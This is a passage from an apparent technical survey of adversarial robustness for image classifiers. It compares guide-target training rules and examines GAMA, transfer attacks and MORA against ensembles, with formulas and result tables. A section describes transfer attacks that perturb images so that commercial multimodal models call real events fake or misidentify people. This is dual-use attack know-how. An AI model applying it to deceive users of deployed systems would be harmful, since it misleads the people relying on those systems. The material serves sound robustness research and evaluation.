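| Training method | Change to the perturbation rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2R | TRADES rule to CAG | 86.00% → 85.68% | 54.04% → 54.65% |
| DYNAT with AWP and a TRADES term | PGD to DYNAT's rule | 88.41% → 86.21% | 54.10% → 55.30% |
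| DYNAT with MAIL | PGD to DYNAT's rule | 83.71% → 82.30% | 49.00% → 49.90% |
| ARD | cross-entropy to the RSLAD rule | 84.40% → 84.70% | 49.70% → 50.35% |
| RSLAD | cross-entropy to its own rule | 84.44% → 83.38% | 49.94% → 51.49% |

MAIL gives more weight to training images near a decision boundary. The last two rows come from Zi and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 student for 300 epochs with the same robust teacher each time.

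Robust accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.6 points in all five comparisons, so taking a reference from a second network seems to help training a little. In the D2R comparison, the gain was 61 of the 10,000 test images, but it was over the TRADES rule, so it doesn't show that CAG beats PGD on the true label.

A plausible reason for the gains is that the search for perturbations and the training now use the same quantity. ARD and RSLAD both train the student's output on perturbed images to match the teacher's output on clean ones. The RSLAD rule finds the images where this mismatch is largest, while the cross-entropy rule finds images where the true label has low probability. D2R also trains the target to match the guide's output, so CAG aligns the search with the training in the same way. This could explain the gains even if CAG's images don't fool the target more often than PGD's.

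The choice of reference network also matters. When Zi and colleagues took RSLAD's labels from a teacher trained only on clean images, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.49% to 42.87%. Ordinary label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong classes, gave 47.88%. These tests changed the labels in both the training loss and the attack, so the change to the attack may not have caused the drop. D2R's guide is also less extreme than a fixed clean teacher because it learns alongside the target. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a clean network's output makes a good reference.

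### Is DYNAT's gain due to the guide?

DYNAT has the largest gain of any guide-target method in the table, 1.2 points, but also the largest loss of clean accuracy, 2.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered clean accuracy from 62.29% to 58.87%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed at 35.09%, and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 31.50% to 32.10%.

A defender can trade clean accuracy for robustness by adjusting the TRADES weight. When Liu and colleagues raised that weight from 0 to 1 in the version of DYNAT with AWP, CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.0 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.9. The new perturbation rule gained less robustness per point of clean accuracy lost. The returns probably diminish as the weight rises, but a run with a weight above 1 would show whether the new rule adds anything beyond what a higher weight gives. CAG lost only 0.32 points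 of clean accuracy while gaining 0.61 points of robustness, so this objection applies less to D2R.

The size of DYNAT's effect is also puzzling, because its rule differs from PGD only on images the guide gets wrong, and few of those should remain by the later epochs. If the comparison run used PGD with the true label, the two runs followed almost the same rule for much of training. Most of the difference would then have to come from the early epochs, when the guide makes many mistakes.

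The comparison run may instead have used the TRADES search. Its loss included a TRADES term, and researchers often call that search PGD too; torchattacks describes it as PGD based on KL divergence. If so, switching to DYNAT's rule would mostly have meant replacing KL divergence with cross-entropy, and the guide may have contributed little. A third run, with cross-entropy on the true label and everything else the same, would separate the guide's effect from the effect of changing the loss.

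### Letting the second network shape the search

Unlike CAG, some distillation methods also give the perturbed image x′ to the second network. AdaAD, from *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), does this when it searches for disagreement between the teacher and the student. The teacher's output changes with x′, so part of the gradient passes through the teacher. The perturbation therefore depends on both networks' weights, whereas a single CAG step does not depend on the guide's weights once G(x) is known.

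*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that searches of this kind have tended to produce more robust students. They take a lot of compute because each step needs a backward pass through a large teacher. The paper makes the search nearly four times as fast, with comparable robustness, by computing the teacher's logits and gradient once, on the clean image, and using them to estimate how the teacher's output changes at later steps.

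The advantage isn't consistent, however. Li and colleagues compared AdaAD with RSLAD, whose teacher receives only the clean image when the search runs:

| Dataset and student | RSLAD, accuracy under AutoAttack | AdaAD, accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.49% | 52.02% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 50.28% | 49.95% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 28.00% | 27.80% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 | 26.94% | 25.55% |

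AdaAD did better in only one of the four settings. The two methods also use different training losses, so the table can't isolate the effect of the search. Searching for disagreement may not produce a good attack, because the search can succeed by finding an image that fools the teacher but not the student.

CGARD, Li and colleagues' method, avoids this by using a separate image for each network. Each step changes both images to widen the gap between the two networks' outputs, but CGARD resets the teacher's image to the clean one if the step makes the teacher less confident in the true class than it was on the clean image. The teacher's gradient changes only the teacher's image, so a white-box step on the student still updates the student's image, but the teacher output used as the reference now changes during the search.

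Li and colleagues compared this joint search with a sequential version, which finds the teacher's image first, then holds the teacher's output fixed while attacking the student. The joint search, which lets the teacher's output change during the attack, raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.01% to 52.46%. It lowered clean accuracy from 84.25% to 82.96%, about the same drop as in the other ablations. The sequential version also built its teacher images by a different procedure, which may account for part of the gain.

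### Why a good training perturbation can be a weak attack

A training perturbation is useful if the weight update it causes makes the network more robust on new images. The network is still being trained, the search for a perturbation has about ten steps, and the result depends on the loss used for the update. A perturbation that doesn't change the target's predicted label can still be useful, because the target's output may be far from the one it should learn.

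An attack at test time has a different goal, which is to make a fixed network misclassify the image. The attacker knows the true label and can take hundreds of steps, restart, and keep the best result. Moving the target's output far from the guide's doesn't help unless the image crosses a decision boundary.

The ablations therefore can't establish that CAG or DYNAT's rule is a stronger attack than PGD. Liu and colleagues tested D2R with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. In DYNAT, Liu and colleagues used the same three attacks, running PGD for 10, 20 and 50 steps. Neither paper reports the results of attacking a trained network with CAG or DYNAT's rule.

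DYNAT's formula suggests that its step is unlikely to be a stronger attack than PGD's overall. The two steps are the same on test images that the guide classifies correctly. On the others, DYNAT's step pushes the target away from the guide's wrong answer, which might occasionally produce a different wrong answer but will often favour the right one. The answer for CAG is less clear. The guide's probabilities for the wrong classes could in principle lead the search along a better path, but the worked example gives at least as many reasons to expect a worse one.

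### GAMA, where the clean output did strengthen an attack

A term based on the clean output can strengthen a test attack if the attacker uses it differently. The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA), by Sriramanan and colleagues, increases

−f_y(x′) + max over j ≠ y of f_j(x′) + λ · ‖ f(x′) − f(x) ‖²

where f gives the attacked network's probabilities. The first two terms are the Carlini–Wagner margin, computed on probabilities instead of logits. The third term rewards any movement away from the network's own output on the clean image.

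The weight λ starts at 50 and falls to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps. If the clean output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the current output is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the margin is −0.2 and the squared distance is 0.06. At the starting weight, the third term is therefore 50 × 0.06 = 3.0, which outweighs the margin. From step 25 onwards, the attack optimises only the margin.

Sriramanan and colleagues designed the term to help with the first few steps, when the steepest direction may lead towards a class whose boundary the attack cannot reach. It gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already moved furthest, which acts rather like momentum. It also smooths the loss surface, at least on a network trained with a single-step attack. CAG, by contrast, uses divergence from the guide as its only objective throughout and never switches to the margin.

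On ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, a single 100-step run of GAMA left between 2.1 and 5.4 points less accuracy than PGD with cross-entropy. It also beat FAB, the best of the other untargeted attacks on most of the networks, by 0.3 to 1.1 points in about a sixth of the time. An ablation on the TRADES network separates the causes:

| Attack on the TRADES network | Accuracy after 10 steps | Accuracy after 100 steps |
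|---|---|---|
| PGD on the cross-entropy | 56.70% | 55.61% |
| PGD on the margin between probabilities | 54.87% | 53.94% |
| With the clean-output term added | 54.96% | 53.73% |
| GAMA | 54.95% | 53.29% |
| GAMA with Frank–Wolfe search | 54.27% | 53.38% |

Over 100 steps, replacing cross-entropy with the margin produced most of the improvement (1.67 points). The clean-output term added 0.21 points, and the full attack, which gradually reduces the term's weight λ to zero, added another 0.44. Over ten steps, with λ constant, the term made no useful difference. Most adversarial training uses ten-step searches, so GAMA's results give little reason to expect a clean reference to strengthen attacks of that length.

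The attack in the last row uses a different search method, Frank–Wolfe, which replaces the current perturbation with a weighted average of itself and the corner of the budget that the gradient points to. This moves the perturbation further in a few steps, which explains the method's advantage after ten steps.

These differences between attacks are larger than the gains from the new training rules. On the public leaderboard that Zhang, Yu and colleagues maintain for the same TRADES network, the best attack reduces accuracy to 52.92%, which is 3.7 points lower than the accuracy under a basic 20-step attack. Sriramanan and colleagues reduced it to 53.01% by combining GAMA with attacks that target specific wrong classes and using 20 restarts.

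Sriramanan and colleagues then trained networks on GAMA's perturbations, which tests whether a stronger attack makes better training data. With single-step training, their ResNet-18 reached 47.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.12% for the best-known earlier single-step method, although their method also changed the training loss.

The benefit almost disappeared with ten-step training. Alternating the Frank–Wolfe version of GAMA with the usual TRADES search raised accuracy under AutoAttack from TRADES's 48.75% to 49.62% with a ResNet-18, but only from 53.18% to 53.32% with a WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy on the larger network fell from 84.92% to 83.58%. Using GAMA at every iteration, which is the stronger attack, improved accuracy less. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that single-step training is limited by the strength of the attack, and multi-step training by the amount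 of training data.

The missing test of CAG could also follow the design of the GAMA ablation. An evaluator would run PGD and CAG on the same trained network, with the same starting points, steps and budget, and change only the reference. The guide would process each clean test image only once. A fairer version for CAG would start with the divergence from the guide and fade it out in favour of the margin, as GAMA does with the network's own clean output. If this version lowered accuracy further than GAMA, the guide would have strengthened the attack in a way that the network's own output could not.

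## Do the perturbations transfer to other models?

A perturbation that is no stronger than PGD's on the network it was computed on could still be useful to an attacker if it fools other networks more often. An attacker without the target's weights depends on this transfer. It works when the source and target networks respond to the same changes in an image, and a short calculation shows how much they need to have in common.

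### How much of an attack carries over

Let g_s be the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the pixels, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss. A single full-budget step on the source gives the perturbation ε · sign(g_s). To a first approximation, it raises the target's loss by

ε · g_t · sign(g_s)

where the product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. An attacker with the target's weights would use the target's own signs, which raises its loss by ε · ‖g_t‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute values in g_t.

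Take an image of three pixels, with source gradient g_s = (3, −1, 2) and target gradient g_t = (2, 1, 1). The source gradient's signs are (+1, −1, +1), so the transferred perturbation raises the target's loss by ε × (2 − 1 + 1) = 2ε. This is half the increase from a white-box step, which is ε × (2 + 1 + 1) = 4ε. The signs disagree only on the second pixel, which accounts for a quarter of the target's total absolute gradient. A wrong sign reduces the increase by twice the pixel's share, because the pixel's contribution is subtracted instead of added. If the signs disagree on pixels that account for half of the total, the transferred perturbation doesn't raise the target's loss at all.

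*DRIFT* (2025) is a defence that trains several image filters to have dissimilar gradients. It uses the same expansion to limit how often a perturbation computed on one filter fools the others.

An attacker often needs far less than half. Suppose an undefended network gives a wrong answer once its loss rises by 2, and a white-box step would raise it by 20. A transferred perturbation then succeeds even if only 10% of the effect carries over. If a robust network fails at the same rise of 2 but a white-box step raises its loss by only 2.2, about 91% of the effect has to carry over, so the source's gradient signs must be almost perfect. Adversarial training can therefore stop most transferred perturbations without making the two networks' gradients any less alike.

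The calculation covers a single small step, and taking more steps doesn't necessarily improve transfer. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, note that an attack with many small steps is much stronger on the source network than a single-step attack but transfers less well. The later steps probably exploit details of the source network's loss surface that other networks don't share. Gradients that change quickly from point to point also weaken the link between gradient similarity and transfer, which is why TRS's bound includes a smoothness term.

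### Which networks share weaknesses

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) collects several explanations for failed transfer. The two networks' gradients may point in different directions near the image, the networks may rely on different non-robust features, or their internal features may be only weakly correlated. If any of these explanations is right, similar networks should share more adversarial examples than dissimilar ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between ordinary networks from the same family, such as a smaller and a larger DenseNet.

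Adversarial training seems to make networks sensitive to more similar parts of the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared these sensitivities across classifiers. The similarity was near zero between two ordinary classifiers and between an ordinary and a robust one, but consistently positive between two robust classifiers, even when their architectures differed. Transfer followed the same pattern. Among robust classifiers, plain PGD did about as well as OPS, an attack designed to transfer.

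This doesn't contradict the high transfer that Ravikumar and colleagues found between ordinary ResNet-18s, because those networks differed only in their random starting weights.

*Defense That Attacks* offers the explanation that adversarially trained networks tend to base their predictions on the same meaningful regions of an image, while an ordinary network relies on narrower details more specific to it. A perturbation that disrupts a meaningful region is therefore likely to work on other networks, especially robust ones. As a side effect, publishing a robust network gives attackers a better source model for attacking private ones.

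### Three different transfer tests

Guide-target training involves two networks, so a claim that its perturbations do or don't transfer can refer to three different tests:

| Perturbation computed on | Network it has to fool | Results in the LBGAT, D2R, AdaGAT and DYNAT papers |
|---|---|---|
| The guide | The target trained alongside it | None |
| The target, with the guide's output as a reference | Unrelated networks | None |
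| An outside network | The target | LBGAT only |

The guide learns mainly from clean images, so its perturbations may transfer poorly to a robust target. But training also pulls the two networks' outputs together, and AdaGAT does this more strongly than LBGAT. If their gradients also become more alike, the guide would be a better source of perturbations than an unrelated clean network. That may not happen, because two networks can give the same output for an image and still respond differently to small changes in it. This would be easy to test, since it needs only PGD on the guide and one pass of each perturbed image through the target.

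The middle row is the relevant one for CAG. The guide never receives the perturbed image, so although the perturbation is "built from both networks", CAG doesn't attack two source models at once, which is a well-known way to improve transfer. If perturbations computed on a D2R target transferred well, the reason might be the target's robustness rather than CAG. To find out whether CAG adds anything, an evaluator would compute PGD and CAG perturbations on the same target and try both sets on the same outside networks.

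### LBGAT's transfer tests

Cui and colleagues ran 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031 on a naturally trained WideResNet-34-10, then applied the perturbed images to defended networks with the same architecture. They repeated the test with robust source models. On CIFAR-100, their best model was 12.83 points more accurate than TRADES when the source was naturally trained and 8.60 points more accurate when it was robust. Their full results give a less favourable picture:

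| Dataset and network attacked | Clean accuracy | Natural source | Robust source | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 56.51% | 55.52% | 41.67% | 30.93% |
| CIFAR-100, LBGAT | 70.03% | 68.35% | 50.27% | 33.01% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.92% | 83.30% | 67.18% | 56.61% |
| CIFAR-10, LBGAT | 88.22% | 87.20% | 68.45% | 57.55% |

On CIFAR-100, LBGAT was already 13.52 points ahead on clean images, and its lead shrank slightly to 12.83 points under the transfer attack from the natural source. The attack lowered TRADES's accuracy by 0.99 points and LBGAT's by 1.68. It changed so few answers that it is hardly useful for comparing the two defences' robustness, and the 12.83-point lead is essentially a difference in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LBGAT lost slightly less than TRADES (1.02 points against 1.62), but both losses were again very small.

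The robust sources did far more damage, as the work on shared weaknesses would predict. But Cui and colleagues attacked TRADES with perturbations from LBGAT and LBGAT with perturbations from TRADES, so the two defences faced different attacks and their scores are not directly comparable. If LBGAT is the better source model, TRADES would score lower even if both were equally robust, and the comparison would overstate LBGAT's lead. It would understate the lead if TRADES were the better source. Attacking both defences with perturbations from the same third robust network would remove the problem.

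Even taken at face value, the robust-source results don't show that LBGAT resists transfer better. On CIFAR-100, it lost 19.76 points from its clean accuracy, while TRADES lost 14.84. LBGAT's higher clean accuracy could explain its larger drop. Cui and colleagues also attacked a version of TRADES with a lower robustness weight, again using LBGAT as the source. That version had a clean accuracy of 62.37% and lost 20.05 points, more than the TRADES version with lower clean accuracy.

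### Attacking several source models at once

Cui and colleagues used one source model at a time and an attack not designed for transfer. A more determined attacker would use several sources, because their errors can offset each other. In the three-pixel example, suppose the attacker adds a second source with the gradient (2, 3, −1). Alone, it also achieves half of the white-box effect, because it has the wrong sign on the third pixel. The sum of the two sources' gradients is (5, 2, 1), which has the right sign on every pixel and achieves the full effect. This works only if the sources have different errors, so adding a near-copy of the first source wouldn't help.

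Dong and colleagues wanted to defeat defences that had resisted transferred perturbations. They observed that defended models often base their predictions on different regions of an image from those that ordinary models use, so a perturbation fitted closely to one ordinary model misses its mark. Their translation-invariant attack looks for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

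maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · L( Tᵢⱼ(x′), y )

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, up to ten pixels each way, and the weights wᵢⱼ are smaller for larger shifts. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow. But image classifiers respond in nearly the same way to slightly shifted images, so the attacker can get almost the same result by computing one gradient and blurring it. For example, if neighbouring pixels have gradients of 4, −1 and 3, and the blur uses weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle value changes from −1 to 1.25 and now has the same sign as its neighbours. Blurring makes the perturbation smoother and less dependent on exactly which parts of the image the source model relies on.

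They tested eight defences on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255. All the source models were undefended. The starting point was an existing attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, and the figures are averages over the eight defences:

| Source models | Existing attack | With the translation-invariant method |
|---|---|---|
| One (Inception v3) | 19.7% fooled | 41.1% fooled |
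| Four | 61.9% fooled | 82.0% fooled |

Using four source models instead of one helped more than blurring the gradient, and the two gains largely added up. However, none of the eight defences was a PGD-trained network like LBGAT's target. Three were trained on perturbations from a fixed set of other models, and most of the others cleaned up or altered the image before classifying it.

### The Common Weakness Attack

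Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, asked which of the many images that fool all the sources is most likely to fool a new model as well. They write the attacker's loss so that a lower value means a more successful attack. For each model i, let pᵢ be the nearest image at which the attack on that model works best. At another image x, the loss is approximately

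L(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

where Hᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss at pᵢ and measures how sharply the loss curves there. With a single pixel, a curvature of 20 and a distance of 0.1, the second term is 0.1. If the curvature is only 2, it falls to 0.01. If the distance doubles, it quadruples.

A perturbed image should therefore transfer best if it lies in a flat region of the loss and close to every model's best point. Chen and colleagues call such a point a common weakness. Their argument assumes that the curvature of the loss is unrelated to the distance from those best points, and its strength depends on how closely the source models resemble the new model.

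Each iteration of the attack starts with a small step that makes the image less effective at fooling the source models. If the image was in a narrow dip in the loss, this step moves it out, and the search continues towards flatter regions. The attack then updates the image on each source model in turn, scaling every gradient to the same length, and uses the total movement as the direction for the real update. Chen and colleagues prove that updating on one model after another favours images where the models' gradients point the same way, which their theory connects with being close to each model's optimum.

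The experiments used six ImageNet classifiers as sources (four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks) and 31 other models and defences as targets. Against adversarially trained ResNets, the attack's success rate was about 40 points higher than that of existing methods. Combined with another transfer attack, it succeeded 97.5% of the time against DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean up the image before classification.

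The improvement against robust networks fits the evidence that such networks share weaknesses. Existing attacks averaged the sources' logits, so the four ordinary networks outweighed the two robust ones. Chen and colleagues' method made better use of the robust sources. But their budget was 16/255, and designers usually train robust ImageNet classifiers to withstand 4/255. High success at the larger budget doesn't mean that these networks would fail as often within the limits they were built for.

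### How much more source models help

Each extra source model improves transfer only modestly. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), going from three source models to four raised the average success rate against eight target models from 40.6% to 45.2%, and memory use from 13.3 to 18.4 gigabytes. The paper's own method draws on four sources but runs only three at each step. It reached the same 45.2% with the memory needed for three.

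Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 source models. They ran targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 and found that the success rate closely followed

success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of sources and α and C depend on the setting. Each doubling adds the same number of points, so going from 32 sources to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The rate can't keep rising for ever, because it reaches a ceiling at 100%. Untargeted attacks came so close to that ceiling that Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see the trend at all.

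Simple averaging doesn't scale in this way because the gradients of many ordinary source models conflict and largely cancel out. If 30 gradients of equal length were all perpendicular to one another, their average would be 18% as long as each one. Liu and colleagues found the logarithmic trend only with methods that reduce this conflict, such as the Common Weakness Attack.

Adding source models also raised the success rate against defended models, by more than 30 points against DiffPure, 20 against adversarially trained networks and 70 against a defence that removes noise from the image. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that simply adding source models can break adversarial training is too broad, because the two adversarially trained networks they attacked came from early methods that train on single-step perturbations. The same may not hold for a PGD-trained network, although a large set of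 robust source models would be natural to try.

### Transfer to deployed multimodal models

The clearest recent evidence that transfer works in practice comes from commercial models that accept images and text. Their developers keep the weights secret, so attackers usually compute perturbations on CLIP models, publicly available networks trained to match images with captions. A CLIP model turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. The attacker changes the pixels until the image's embedding is close to that of a different image or phrase.

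Targeted transfer used to be difficult. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that a standard transfer attack could fool some classifiers 87.9% of the time when any wrong answer counted, but at most about 20% of the time when it had to produce a chosen one. Two years later, Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-4o using 12 CLIP models as sources. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, GPT-4o described the chosen object in 99% of images when the object was a cat and 52% when it was a car. The average over five objects was about 86%, compared with about 47% at 8/255.

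Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, deliberately used only existing methods. They ran ordinary PGD for 15,000 steps on several CLIP models, mostly with a budget of 8/255. In one test, they perturbed eight photographs of well-known historical events towards the phrase "fake news" and asked commercial models whether the events were real. In another, they perturbed photographs of ten public figures towards one another, making 90 images, and asked the models to name the person.

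| Model | Called the real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | refuses to name people | refuses to name people |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses to name people | refuses to name people |

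Hiding a person's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Success depended heavily on the budget, and at 4/255 almost none of the identity attacks produced the chosen name. Images with prominent text were harder to disguise because the models could still read the words. To pass off one medicine as another, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the budget to 32/255. When they perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model.

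The researchers suggest that these perturbations transfer because they carry visible traces of the target concept. When they adjusted random noise to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared in the image. Such a perturbation should work on any model that interprets images in roughly the way CLIP does. Attacks that try to make a model break its safety rules transfer much less reliably. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* cites an extensive effort that failed to make such images transfer between vision-language models of one common type.

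Newer models are not clearly safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier attack averaged 45.2% on the same images, so a better attack added more than 20 points without any change to the models. However, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred perturbations better than small GPT-4.1 models did.

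These rates depend on what counts as success. Many of the papers score how closely the model's description of the perturbed image matches the chosen target, and count the attack as successful above some threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also gives results for a strict threshold of 0.9 out of 1. At that threshold, its own attack, the strongest in the comparison, succeeded only 3.8% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. The models' descriptions often moved towards the target without matching it closely. A looser match may still mislead a user, but success rates from different papers can't be compared unless the papers use the same threshold.

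### When a transfer attack fails

A failed transfer attack may mean that the target is robust, or only that the attacker chose the wrong source model. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on the particular pair of models. The similarity that mattered was a shared underlying architecture for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another. A defence could therefore do well against attacks from one source model and badly against attacks from another that differs in only one respect.

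Attackers can also train a source model to imitate the target. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) did this for nine defences, including ADP, in *Beware the Black-Box*. Their attacker has some of the training images and replaces the original labels with the defended model's answers. The attacker then trains a new network on these answers and computes perturbations on that network. Because the new network learns the defence's mistakes as well as its correct answers, it should match the defence more closely than a network trained on the true labels. Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25 points.

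An attacker who knows the training method can use it to train their own source model, which roughly halved DVERGE's accuracy under transfer attack. Cui and colleagues tested transfer attacks from naturally trained, TRADES and LBGAT networks, but they did not attack an LBGAT network from a second LBGAT network, which could well be the most damaging source.

A stronger test of a guide-trained target would generate perturbations using the guide, a second network trained by the same method, a PGD-trained network and a network trained on the target's own outputs. It would attack these networks singly and together, and count an image as robust only if no perturbation fooled the target. The result would estimate how the target fares against a well-prepared outsider, which would be useful to an operator who can keep the weights secret. It would be a poor estimate of the target's robustness if the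 weights leaked. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT was 17 percentage points less accurate under white-box PGD than against perturbations from a robust source model.

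## Do ensembles hold when the attacker knows how they combine predictions?

An attacker who has an ensemble's weights needs only one perturbation that makes the combined prediction wrong, as DVERGE's white-box results showed. How hard this is depends partly on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs, and a test that ignores the combination rule can overstate robustness by tens of percentage points.

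### A stalled search and a losing majority

Suppose three members classify a photograph of a dog, and the only classes are "dog" and "truck". A member's margin is its logit for "dog" minus its logit for "truck", so a positive margin means that the member is right. The ensemble sums the logits, so it is right when the three margins add up to more than zero. The attacker changes the image along a single direction, and t is the share of the budget used, from −1 to 1:

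| Member | Margin | Slope at t = 0 | Margin at t = 0 | Margin at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2t − 2t² | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 + 2t − 2t² | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | 3 − 4t² | 0 | +3 | −1 |

The attacker could fool member 1 by raising t above about 0.37, or member 2 by lowering it below −0.37. But the two members' slopes cancel at the original image, so the ensemble's gradient is zero there and PGD has no direction to follow, even though the ensemble fails at the edge of the budget.

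A zero gradient can also be a sign of real robustness. If the first two margins were 1 − 2t and 1 + 2t, the sum would be 3 everywhere and no value of t would fool the ensemble. PGD would stall at the original image in both cases, so a tester can't tell from the stall alone whether the ensemble is robust.

PGD would succeed in this example with a random start, because it uses only the sign of the slope, and any small step away from zero makes the slope positive or negative. Real images have thousands of pixel values, so the members' gradients seldom cancel exactly. They cancel in part, and the remaining gradient may point in a direction that does little to fool any member. Methods like GAL, which train members to have dissimilar gradients, make this more likely.

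At t = 1, the ensemble gives the wrong answer although two of its three members are right, because member 1's margin of −3 outweighs the other two members' margins of +1. A majority vote on the same image would still give "dog". Averaging probabilities would too, but only narrowly, because the members give "dog" probabilities of 0.05, 0.73 and 0.73, which average 0.503. The attacker therefore needs to know which rule the ensemble uses.

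### Weighting the members by their influence

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, designed an attack for this situation. MORA, the model-reweighing attack, gives each member a weight that reflects how easily that member can sway the ensemble:

λₘ = ∂k_E / ∂kₘ

Here kₘ is the margin of member m, its output for the true class minus its highest output for a wrong class, and k_E is the ensemble's margin, defined the same way. All three ways of combining predictions give zero weight to a member that is already wrong.

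With summed logits, every member that is still right gets the same weight. With averaged probabilities, the weight of such a member is

λₘ = s_w · (1 + s_y − s_w) / (τM)

where s_y and s_w are the member's probabilities for the true class and the strongest wrong class, and M is the number of members. The temperature τ divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher τ gives less extreme probabilities. MORA approximates a majority vote with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability on each member's top class. The weights then follow the same formula, with a separate temperature.

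The temperature τ matters a good deal. Suppose there are two classes and two members, one favouring the right class by 6 logits and the other by 1. At τ = 1, their weights are 0.005 and 0.39 (omitting the division by τM), so the confident member has almost no effect on the attack. Differentiating the averaged probabilities directly has nearly the same effect, which is one reason PGD does poorly against these ensembles. Yu and colleagues raised τ to 5 for averaged probabilities and 10 for votes. At τ = 5, the two weights are 0.36 and 0.50, so both members influence the attack.

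MORA then runs PGD, with momentum and a shrinking step size, on the loss

CE( β · norm(Σ λₘ zₘ) + (1 − β) · norm(z_E), y )

where zₘ is a member's logits and z_E is the ensemble's output. The norm operation divides each set of outputs by its current margin, so that the true class always leads by exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient can't vanish because the ensemble is too confident.

The second term, which uses the ensemble's own output, is needed because the weighted term alone can move the search in the wrong direction. In the three-member example, member 1's weight drops to zero once t passes 0.37. The weighted term would then target member 2 and push t back down, although the ensemble fails only when t reaches 0.87. The second term keeps pushing t upwards. The best balance between the terms varies between ensembles, so MORA tries five values of β from 0 to 1, with 100 steps each.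 A stronger version adds 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes, for 1,400 steps in all. AutoAttack needs up to 4,900 steps by the same count.

### What MORA did to four defences

Yu and colleagues attacked ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10. They used existing trained models for ADP, GAL and DVERGE, and trained TRS themselves with its designers' code. With averaged probabilities, which all four defences use, the stronger version of MORA left these accuracies:

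| Defence | Members | PGD, ε = 0.01 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.01 | MORA, ε = 0.01 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.02 | MORA, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 8 | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 3 | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 8 | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 23.0% | 16.9% |
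| TRS | 3 | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| TRS | 8 | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The effect is largest for the eight-member GAL ensemble. Even with 500 steps, PGD overstated its robustness by 26 points at a budget of 0.01, and AutoAttack overstated it by 10. Partial cancellation would produce this result.

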